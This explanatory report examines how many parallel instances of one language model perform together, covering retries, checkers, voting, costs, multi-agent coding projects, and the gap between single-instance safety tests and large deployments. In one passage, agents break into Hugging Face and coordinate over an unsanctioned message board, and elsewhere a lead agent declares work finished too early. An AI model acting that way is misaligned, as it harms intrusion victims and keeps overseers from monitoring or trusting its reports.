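# Collective capability of many parallel instances of one AI model

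## What it means to run many instances of one model

The collective capability of an AI model is what many running copies of it can accomplish together. Operators of a widely used model rarely run just one copy, and software products increasingly use several copies for a single job. But tests of what a model can do usually give a task to one copy and record how far it gets.

The models in this report are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce them one at a time. Each extra token takes more computation, so tokens also serve as a measure of computation. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once.

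A model alone only turns text into more text. To do anything else, it needs a harness, which is software that supplies its prompts, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results, keeps notes and starts another attempt after a failure. An agent is a model working in this way, in a loop of choosing an action, reading the outcome and choosing again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one such loop controlled by one copy of the model, however many tools it uses. An instance is one running copy with its own context, tools and task, and a population is all the instances that work on a common goal or run in the same deployment. Instances of one model share the same weights, the numbers that training fixes. They behave differently only because they have read different things and because each token is chosen partly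 by chance.

According to the research group Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, while one instance needs only a few dozen to run. The operator can add an instance without retraining the model by loading the same weights onto another set of chips, which can include the chips used for training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a new model could run "millions" of copies of it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that if each copy uses a hundred times as much computation on its task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

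### Four ways to use the copies

The simplest arrangement gives every instance the same task and keeps each from seeing the others' work. Someone writing a wedding toast, for example, might ask for twenty drafts and read out the best one. This helps only if there is a way to identify the best draft. The speaker can choose a toast by taste, while technical work may be checked by running a test suite, verifying a proof with a program, or trying an exploit to see whether it works. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro as products that run several instances on one problem in this way.

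Instances can also do the same job on many targets. Epoch AI gives the example of a hundred copies each answering one email, rather than the emails being answered one at a time. Nobody has to merge the replies, and a bad reply to one message doesn't affect the others. Output grows with the number of instances as long as there are messages left to assign.

A divided task goes wrong more easily because the parts have to fit together. To plan a long holiday, one instance might look into flights, another into hotels and another into visas. An orchestrator, the instance that assigns the parts and combines the results, then writes the itinerary. If one instance finds a cheap hotel in a town that the flight doesn't reach, the plan won't work. Anthropic's Claude Research feature splits up research questions in a similar way.

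In the last arrangement, the instances share findings as they work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave small teams of agents a forum where any member could post or read at any time, with no roles and no manager. The agents mostly posted what they had tried and how it scored. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Agents can also set up such a channel without permission. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 coordinated over an unsanctioned message board.

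Real systems mix these arrangements. Researchers often classify systems by which agents can communicate with each other, and Kim and colleagues use a typical scheme. In it, "independent" agents send results only to an aggregator, "centralized" agents communicate only with an orchestrator, and "decentralized" agents all communicate with each other. "Hybrid" systems have an orchestrator and some communication between peers. The hundred emails don't fit naturally into this scheme because there is nothing to aggregate, but they still matter for estimating what a population of instances can do in the world.

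### Sooner, more, or otherwise out of reach

Saying that a thousand instances are "more capable" than one can mean that they finish a job sooner, complete more work in total, or succeed where a single instance would fail even with ample time. People often confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

The gain in speed is the easiest to show. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's figure that running parts of the work in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex queries. When the jobs are separate, as with the emails, the gain in total output hardly needs an experiment to prove it. Neither result implies that many instances can do anything that one instance could not do given enough time. Speed can still decide the outcome when there is a deadline. For example, an intruder who needs a week to exploit a flaw fails if the defender repairs it in a day.

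Testing the claim about success requires giving the lone instance more time to see whether it catches up. Wang and colleagues did this on a machine-learning problem scored from 0 to 100, using a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. A single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and then levelled off, averaging 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared a forum and worked six hours each, the same total agent-hours as the single agent's twelve-hour run, raised the average by 5.4 points. However, a difference in average score on one task does not show that the pair can solve a problem the lone agent never could.

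Whether a group of instances can do something that one instance could not do with "ample time" depends on how the single instance is run. If only the best of several separate attempts counts, a harness can run the attempts one after another on a single set of chips, wiping the context between them, and get the same result later. The group's only advantage is then speed. The claim that the group has a distinct ability is stronger when the comparison is with one continuous session, which can fill its context window or stick to a poor first idea. It is stronger still when several things have to happen at the same moment.

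### Equal hours or equal tokens

A fixed-time comparison gives a single instance and the population the same number of hours, so the population uses many more tokens in total. A fixed-compute comparison gives both sides the same total number of tokens, so each member of a population of ten gets about a tenth of what the single instance gets. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes the choice under a fixed budget as scaling up (making one agent stronger) or scaling out (running more agents).

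Whether a population of instances outperforms a single instance can depend on whether the comparison gives them equal time or equal total effort. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each hour of work has a 10 percent chance of solving a puzzle, whoever does the work, and that ten instances spend a fifth of their effort on messages to each other. In one hour they do eight hours of useful work, so their chance of success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single instance. If the single instance gets ten hours, which is the same total effort, its chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and it does better than the population. But if it never gives up its first idea, the extra nine hours add nothing, its chance stays at 10 percent, and the population does better in both comparisons.

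Published results follow the same pattern. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave between 1 and 1,024 instances the same six hours to rebuild a piece of software, and the largest group did best. One instance would need 256 days to work as many hours as that group did in total. Claude Research beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal test, but Epoch AI notes that it used 3.75 times as many tokens, and attributes many gains of this kind to the extra tokens. Epoch AI thinks the models of 2025 could not have made good use of so many tokens inside one context, and that spreading them over several instances was a way to make them useful.

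Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require a chain of several facts. With 500 tokens per question, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent across four models and two question sets, while debate between agents, the best of five multi-agent designs, averaged 38.0 percent. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above 100 tokens, the smallest tested. At 100 tokens, neither approach produced useful reasoning.

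Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as several agents that pass messages. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents would pass along instead. Since M derives from C, the data processing inequality gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A summary cannot hold more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. The argument is sound, but it assumes that one agent holds all the material and uses it perfectly. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that the single agent's advantage can disappear when a long or noisy context makes it lose track.

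With equal compute, a team can do better or worse than a single instance, depending on the task. Kim and colleagues equalized the total number of reasoning rounds, giving each team member fewer rounds and the lone agent more. The best teams scored 80.8 percent above the single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily, and the worst scored 70.0 percent below it on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. The size of the compute budget also matters. *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes a system for writing verified code, reports the point at which starting a second independent copy becomes better than giving the first copy more calls to the model. That point was about 22 calls for an agent working sequentially and around 1,200 for a group of agents that split the problem into subgoals, so the group could use far more computation before a fresh start became the better option.

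Some researchers fit one formula to both dimensions. *AIRA_2* (2026), on agents that do AI research, models the score of N instances working for t hours as

P(N, t) = 100 · g / (g + 1), with g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1),

where α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Each logarithm flattens out, so doubling the instances or the hours helps less each time. If N × t is fixed, g is largest when βN equals γt, which means that the best plan balances the two and avoids both extremes. The formula is handy for planning, but it cannot settle whether a population succeeds where one instance would fail. It assumes from the start that a single instance with unlimited hours approaches a perfect score.

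Which comparison to use depends on the question. A company deciding how to spend a budget needs to compare results at equal tokens, as does a scientist testing whether cooperation adds anything beyond the spending. Someone estimating what a well-funded laboratory or criminal group could do by a deadline needs to compare results at equal elapsed time, because such a group has no reason to limit itself to one instance's budget.

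### Tests of one instance and inability arguments

In a single-instance test, one instance works alone on a task within a set budget of tokens, time or money. Developers use the results as evidence in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

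The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, put the claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A control argument, by contrast, relies on monitoring or other restrictions to stop the system. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe the usual steps of an inability argument. A team of experts lists ways the system or its users could cause a catastrophe, then devises safe "proxy tasks" that anyone able to carry out those plans should be able to do, such as finding planted weaknesses in a practice network. If the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the real plans either.

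That conclusion applies only to what was tested. If one instance was tested and ten thousand will run, the developer needs a further argument that the conclusion holds for all of them together. Clymer and colleagues give the crudest version of the calculation. If each of n systems independently has a probability p of causing the unacceptable outcome, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten thousand, a modest series of tests would probably never produce the outcome, yet the formula gives a 63 percent chance that at least one of ten thousand instances causes it. They reject the formula as a model of real deployments, partly because a developer who sees a failed attempt will tighten controls before the next one. That objection is fair for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, but it is weaker for an inability argument, which is supposed to hold even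 if outsiders have the weights and nobody is monitoring the model.

The formula also treats the instances as working independently. Clymer and colleagues raise the possibility that a large collection of AI systems could develop a biological weapon by sharing insights, even if no single system could. In that case, p may be zero for a single instance without ruling out success by the group. Ability also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of instances, because some steps have to wait for others, coordination takes time and tokens, and instances with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes.

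## Many independent attempts at the same task

The formula that Clymer and colleagues give for harmful outcomes also applies to success at a task. If N instances each make one attempt without seeing the others' work, and each succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would look useless in an ordinary test. But if a thousand instances each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With three thousand instances, it is 95 percent.

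The formula requires independent attempts, and copies with identical weights can meet this requirement because p already reflects the weights. For a given task and prompt, the attempts are like independent tosses of the same biased coin. If the task needs an idea that the model never has, p is zero for every copy. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked the formula against the results of Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

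### When some tasks are harder than others

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and it is a mistake to put it into the formula. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time on 100 of 1,000 tasks and never on the other 900, its average success rate is one in a thousand. A thousand attempts at each task will solve practically all of the 100 and none of the 900. Coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves, is then about 10 percent, while the formula gives 63 percent for the average rate. More attempts cannot raise coverage above 10 percent.

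*More Bang for the Buck*, a 2026 paper on spending a fixed budget of attempts, gives the general expression as coverage = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ], where E is the average over all tasks. For more than one attempt, this is lower than the coverage calculated from the average p, unless all the tasks are equally hard.

Real benchmarks contain tasks of varying difficulty, including a few on which success is possible but extremely rare. Schaeffer and colleagues show that these few tasks determine the shape of the whole curve once N is large. For instance, if p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after N attempts is 1/(N + 1), which is 9 percent after ten attempts and 1 percent after a hundred. In this example, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes about ten times as many attempts, even though each extra attempt at a single task cuts the chance of failure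 by a constant factor. More generally, if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹, the unsolved share shrinks like N⁻ᵇ. Forecasts of coverage therefore depend on the tasks about which a small sample provides the least information. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fitting a distribution of difficulties, because extending a straight line through the early results predicts poorly.

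### Measurements since 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with test suites as the checker, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43 percent. On programming-contest problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of the same problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

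Pythia-160M, which is smaller still, went from 0.27 percent to 57 percent on a set of mathematics problems called MATH. This result is somewhat suspect because the checker compared only final answers, many of which are small whole numbers, so 10,000 tries probably include many lucky guesses.

Those models are long obsolete, and current ones start much higher. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) had models find and repair planted security flaws in 250 real code repositories. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 67.1 to 79.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 64.2 to 72.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 gained more because it had 66 tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed, while GPT-6 Astra had only 44, having passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and none on 68. Gains can also level off early.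 In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three.

Repeated attempts sometimes solve nothing new. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025, a researcher picked ten problems from a very hard mathematics benchmark that GPT-5 had failed in every earlier run, and ran the model 100 more times on each. It solved none of them. The article estimated that all the models of the time together would solve less than 70 percent of the benchmark, however often they were run. This limit was specific to those models. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 solved 38 percent of the problems in the hardest tier at least once in ten runs, including one that no model had solved before. By September 2026, *AI Agent Swarms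 as Researchers* (2026) reports, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on a revised version of that tier. The problem sets differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but better models clearly solved problems that repeated runs of earlier models could not.

Starting a new attempt isn't always the best use of the money either. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, gave models a simple harness for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, single long attempts succeeded 82.5 percent of the time at an average cost of $138. Groups of three attempts cost $202 to match that rate, although repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets.

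The instructions mattered more than the number of attempts. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, with the same spending limit per attempt. Repetition also didn't help when the same obstacle stopped every attempt. On Erdős 125, one of the six problems, all sixteen attempts ended with Lean running out of time, while AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system, solved it with the same underlying model.

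### What a checker makes possible

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt produces a correct result, but someone still has to find that result. This is easy with a reliable checker, because the harness can run every candidate through it and keep whatever passes. One success in a thousand attempts is then enough, and the other 999 only use up computation.

An attacker who makes several attempts at a software exploit can usually tell which one succeeded, because a working exploit is its own proof. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call this kind of success "self-certifying". Patches are harder to check, because a patch can block the known attack but leave a variant open, or stop the attack by breaking a feature that users need. Their benchmark has purpose-built tests for both problems, which make it possible to identify a good patch among four candidates. A defender with four candidate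 patches for an unknown flaw has no such tests, and so can't simply pick out the good one.

Formal proofs are the other clear case. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Moalla and colleagues settled eight problems that a library of formal conjectures listed as open, and Lean confirmed each result. But Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written. Mathematicians proved the Poincaré conjecture two decades ago, yet the harness produced a short disproof of it because the formal version lacked a hypothesis. Thousands of attempts at a badly written statement will probably produce a proof that doesn't settle the intended problem.

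Most software relies on tests, which let some wrong programs through. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability a, and wrong but able to pass the tests with probability f. If every correct program passes, the share of passing programs that are correct is a/(a + f). More attempts make it more likely that at least one program passes, but they don't change this share. If a and f are both 1 percent, half of the passing programs are wrong. On a harder task, where a is 0.1 percent and f is still 1 percent, ten out of eleven are wrong.

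Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied repeated attempts at short programming exercises. They checked each program with the exercises' original tests, then ran a much larger hidden set of tests on those that passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. If the penalty was large enough, it was best not to use a weak model at all.

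Checkers also sometimes reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 contest problems through the tests, which rejected some correct solutions for 35 of the problems. Such errors waste attempts, but they are less dangerous than accepting wrong solutions, since a later correct solution may still pass.

### Voting and judging

Without a checker, the usual method for short answers is to take the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. Ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of including the right answer at least once, but a vote among a thousand instances will almost certainly choose the common wrong answer, and adding instances makes that more certain. Voting can make a model more reliable when it is usually right,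 but it can't identify a right answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

Brown and colleagues measured coverage on the MATH problems, meaning the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. They also tried selecting the right answers by voting and with a reward model (a model trained to score answers). Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly with either method was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

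Different models can also make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

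Having another instance read the attempts can work much better than voting on their final answers. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran GLM-4.7-Flash eight times on questions that require long web searches. A single attempt was right 27 percent of the time, and at least one of the eight was right on 59 percent of the questions. Voting scored 33 percent, and choosing the attempt with the highest reported confidence scored 51 percent. Another instance of the same model, which could search through the eight transcripts, scored 56 percent, achieving most of the possible improvement over a single attempt without an outside checker. A transcript of a web search may contain the page that confirms an answer, and voting does not use that evidence.

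It is less clear how much a panel of AI judges improves on a single one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges tend to make the same errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Conformity adds to this problem when agents talk to each other.

Choosing among essays or research ideas is harder still, because no two are alike and so there are no matching answers to count. On two sets of tasks with long written answers, Lee and colleagues found that choosing the most confident of eight attempts barely raised the score, from 8.7 to 9.9 on medical questions and from 37.5 to 37.7 on research reports. Having an instance read all eight and write a new answer raised the scores to 28.0 and 45.3. Those gains came from combining material, and an AI judge assigned the scores.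 Judging a research idea may require an experiment, and even reading a thousand proposals for ten minutes each would take a person about a month of full-time work.

### Identical agents and varied agents

If the trouble with voting is that copies repeat each other's mistakes, making the voters different should help. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, using three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and seven sets of questions, ranging from school arithmetic to medicine. Groups of 2 to 16 agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. The agents in a group were either identical or had different personas, such as "a careful logician", different underlying models, or both.

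Their theory starts from how much the agents' outputs reveal about the answer. Let X be the question, Y the right answer and Z₁…Zₙ the outputs. Then

I(Z₁…Zₙ; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z₁…Zₙ) ≤ H(Y | X),

where H measures uncertainty and I the reduction in it. The inequality holds because uncertainty can't fall below zero: a group can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with. The total reduction is also the sum of what each output adds to the earlier ones, so an output that repeats its predecessors adds almost nothing.

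This ceiling is the same for identical and varied agents, so it doesn't explain why one group would do better. To explain that, Yang and colleagues model a group as having K "effective channels", or separate lines of evidence, each with a chance α of uncovering something the others missed. The expected remaining uncertainty is then at most (1 − α)ᴷ times the original. This has the same form as the probability that all attempts fail, but with K in place of N. Adding identical agents increases N but hardly changes K.

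The model assumes that every channel is equally likely to uncover any piece of evidence, independently of the rest, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is idealized. Also, a mathematics question fully determines its answer, so the uncertainty H(Y | X) is, strictly speaking, zero, and the bound is useful only if H describes what a limited reasoner doesn't know.

In the experiments, the gains from adding identical agents levelled off early, at around four. The best-known result is that two varied agents outperformed sixteen identical ones, scoring 67.7 percent against 65.3 in voting and 67.9 against 65.5 in debate. But those two agents had different underlying models as well as different personas, so this is evidence about mixed groups. The figure for identical agents also averages separate runs of the three models, so a weak model lowers it.

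The comparison that changed only the personas is the relevant one for copies of one model. In voting, eight agents with different personas matched sixteen without them, and in debate, twelve matched sixteen. Personas raised the best voting score across all group sizes only from 65.5 to 66.0 percent.

Yang and colleagues measured the answers that groups agreed on, using small models and short questions. Their plateau does not apply to coverage with a checker. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, that coverage kept rising over thousands of attempts by identical instances. Variety can still increase coverage. On the security repairs, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that three different models together solved 226 of 250 tasks, against 198 for the best one alone. The trio had twelve attempts per task and the single model four, so some of the gain comes from the extra attempts. But Opus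 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. An operator with only one model can try to get a similar effect with different prompts, tools or starting points, if these raise p on tasks where it was close to zero.

### Cost per success

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is c/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this ratio to compare models, and sets it to infinity when the success rate is zero. At 50 cents per attempt, a one-in-a-thousand success rate means $500 per success, which is far too much to pay for correcting a typo but very little for settling an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting expected cost per success because a low success rate can matter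 if the people who pose the threat can afford the retries.

Running all the attempts at once saves time but costs more. The figure of c/p assumes that the harness stops at the first success. If it starts a thousand attempts at once with p = 0.001 and lets them all finish, it spends 1,000c for a 63 percent chance of success. That averages about 1,580c per successful batch, compared with the 1,000c given by c/p.

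The same arithmetic applies to a search across many targets. In December 2025, Anthropic described a project in which AI agents examined 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) with no known flaws. In simulation, GPT-5 found two new flaws, a success rate of 0.07 percent. The search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw. The resulting exploits were worth $3,694, slightly more than the search cost.

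Several attempts by a cheap model can solve more tasks than one attempt by a better model, and for less money. On SWE-bench Lite in 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6 percent of the problems for $10.80, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. Similarly, in the security repairs of 2026, four attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 4 cents each, covered 73.6 percent of the tasks, more than any other model managed in one attempt. These costs do not include identifying the good patch, which can cost more than running the model when a person has to do the checking. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image editing, allows 20 seconds of a reviewer's time per image at $50 an hour, which adds 28 cents to every attempt.

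When tasks differ in difficulty, retries become more expensive as they go on. In the earlier example with 100 solvable tasks and 900 impossible ones, each solvable task takes about 100 attempts. But someone who doesn't know which tasks are solvable, and allows up to 1,000 attempts at each, spends about 9,100c per success, nearly all of it on the impossible ones.

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts on 500 software problems, using recorded runs of GPT-5 in a coding harness. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share solved from 59.7 to 70.0 percent, and the average cost per solved problem from $0.70 to $1.32. But each additional problem solved cost $3.02 at the second attempt, $6.96 at the third and $10.14 at the fourth, because the easy problems had already been solved. A company that values a solved problem at $5 should therefore stop after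 two attempts, even though its average cost after four would still be far below $5.

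## Dividing a task and merging the results

Repeated attempts help only if an instance has some chance of finishing the whole task in one attempt. A job like rewriting FFmpeg, a video-processing program with 1.5 million lines of code, is probably too large for that. But many instances can still make progress by working on different parts, as long as the finished parts fit together.

### From plan to merged code

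Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 in which sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. The instances worked for two weeks without an orchestrator and cost just under $20,000.

Carlini did part of the planning in the instructions, which settled a few points of design and specified a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for several types of processor. A mistake at this stage affects all the later work. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a large group of agents build a web browser, but the first version's structure kept it from developing into a full browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin blames the original instructions.

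Splitting the work among parallel instances was easy at first, because the compiler failed many separate tests and each instance could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each instance tried to compile a different small open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task. Every instance ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having sixteen instances didn't help.

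Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files that the new compiler had compiled. Instances could now work on different files and find different bugs, although some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together. The fix depended on a person noticing the problem and on having a working compiler to compare with. A team writing a new kind of program would have no such reference.

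An instance claimed a task by creating a small text file with the task's name. If two instances claimed the same task, Git, the version-control system that combined their changes, forced the second to choose again. Cursor had less success with claims. In its first design, all agents recorded their tasks in a single shared file, which only one agent could lock and change at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and that twenty agents did only as much work as two or three.

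Identical instances also tend to make the same choice when they start together. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch, or separate line of development, called "mvp-game-loop".

Each of Carlini's instances had its own copy of the code, began every session with an empty context, and had to orient itself using notes left by earlier sessions. The instances were bad at judging time and would spend hours running tests. Carlini added an option to run a random sample of 1 or 10 percent of the tests, with a different sample for each instance, so that the group still covered every test.

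Verification became more important late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. But strict checks can delay a large group of agents. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents left their own tasks to fix it. Lin found it better to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors and suggests fixing them before release.

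The instances then had to merge their work. Git reports a conflict when two changes affect the same lines, but it doesn't check whether changes in different places are compatible. If one instance writes a function that returns a list, and another writes code that treats the result as a dictionary, Git will merge the two without warning.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, using pairs of programming requests that affect the same code. In "complementary" pairs, the two changes have to fit together, like the list and the dictionary. In "contradictory" pairs, the obvious ways of meeting the two requests clash, although a careful programmer can satisfy both. A single instance of Claude Opus 4.8 given both requests succeeded on 86 percent of complementary pairs and 62 percent of contradictory ones.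 Two instances working at the same time, each knowing only its own request, succeeded on 57 and 16 percent.

Most of these failures came from combining the two halves. In 58 percent of the contradictory failures, each half passed its own tests, but no way of merging them passed the joint tests. Letting the instances message each other helped only a little. They usually discussed the right things, but about a third of the messages went unread, and recipients read only about a fifth before they started editing. Starting the second instance after the first had finished worked much better, with success rates of 77 and 54 percent, but it gave up the benefit of working in parallel. Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose conflicting requests, as if from people who had not consulted each other, so instances that share a plan should conflict less often.

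Carlini's sixteen instances often ran into merge conflicts in Git but could usually resolve them. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers in larger groups tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own, so Cursor had a neutral third agent resolve the conflicts.

Newer models seem to be better at merging their work, though partly because their agents avoid working on the same files. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over twelve hours. Groups of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 left much of their work unmerged, especially when the groups were large. Groups of Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent rarely worked on the same files as others. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. All the games were bad, even when the agents had merged most of their work.

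Carlini's compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build Linux for three types of processor and compile the game Doom, but the code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. It also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Sixteen instances wrote the compiler in two weeks. Carlini did not test whether a single instance could have done the same in seven or eight months, which is about the same total working time.

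### An orchestrator and its workers

Carlini's instances chose their own tasks, but many coding products put one instance in charge. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that seven have a coordinator that delegates to workers. A coordinator can decide how the parts should fit together and keep two workers from building the same thing. But every plan and report has to pass through its context, so its capacity limits how many workers it can direct.

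Cursor reached this limit more than once. In one design Lin describes, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged the work. The agent began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the job finished too early. Cursor also tried an "integrator" that checked all completed work, but it became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to send their work through it.

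Cursor solved this by dividing the planning as well. A root planner breaks up the job and can hand large pieces to subplanners, which can break them up again, so no planner has to follow the whole job in detail. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested it.

Later in 2026, Cursor tested an improved version of this system by having its agents write SQLite, a widely used database, from scratch in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Lin ran the old and new systems with the same models and time limit, and scored them on a hidden test suite with millions of database queries. After four hours, the new system passed between 73 and 85 percent of the suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11 and 77 percent. All of the new system's runs later reached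 100 percent.

The old system did worst when Grok 4.5 filled every role. It saved 68,000 changes in about two hours, around 70 times the new system's rate, but most of this work was probably wasted. Cursor stopped the run after more than 70,000 merge conflicts, while the new system had fewer than a thousand in four hours. One file, edited by 1,173 different agents, accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts. Planners had also duplicated each other's work, leaving three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries.

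In the new system, planners had to make sure that no two parts of the plan settled the same design question. They recorded their decisions in shared documents, and an outside agent broke up any file that had grown too large. The results show that coordination made a large difference, but not which change mattered most, because Cursor made these changes together with several others, including the neutral agent for conflicts and a new version-control system.

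The choice of models affected cost more than quality. Using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565. A mixed group, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, cost $1,339. Workers used at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run, so most of the saving came from them. They cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the mixed one. According to Lin, few moments in a large job need the best model, and a cheaper one can follow detailed instructions once a strong planner has written them.

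Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 alone on the same job, but graded those runs only informally. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to organize a group, but provides little evidence about whether a group does better than one instance.

### Agensh and the self-organized design

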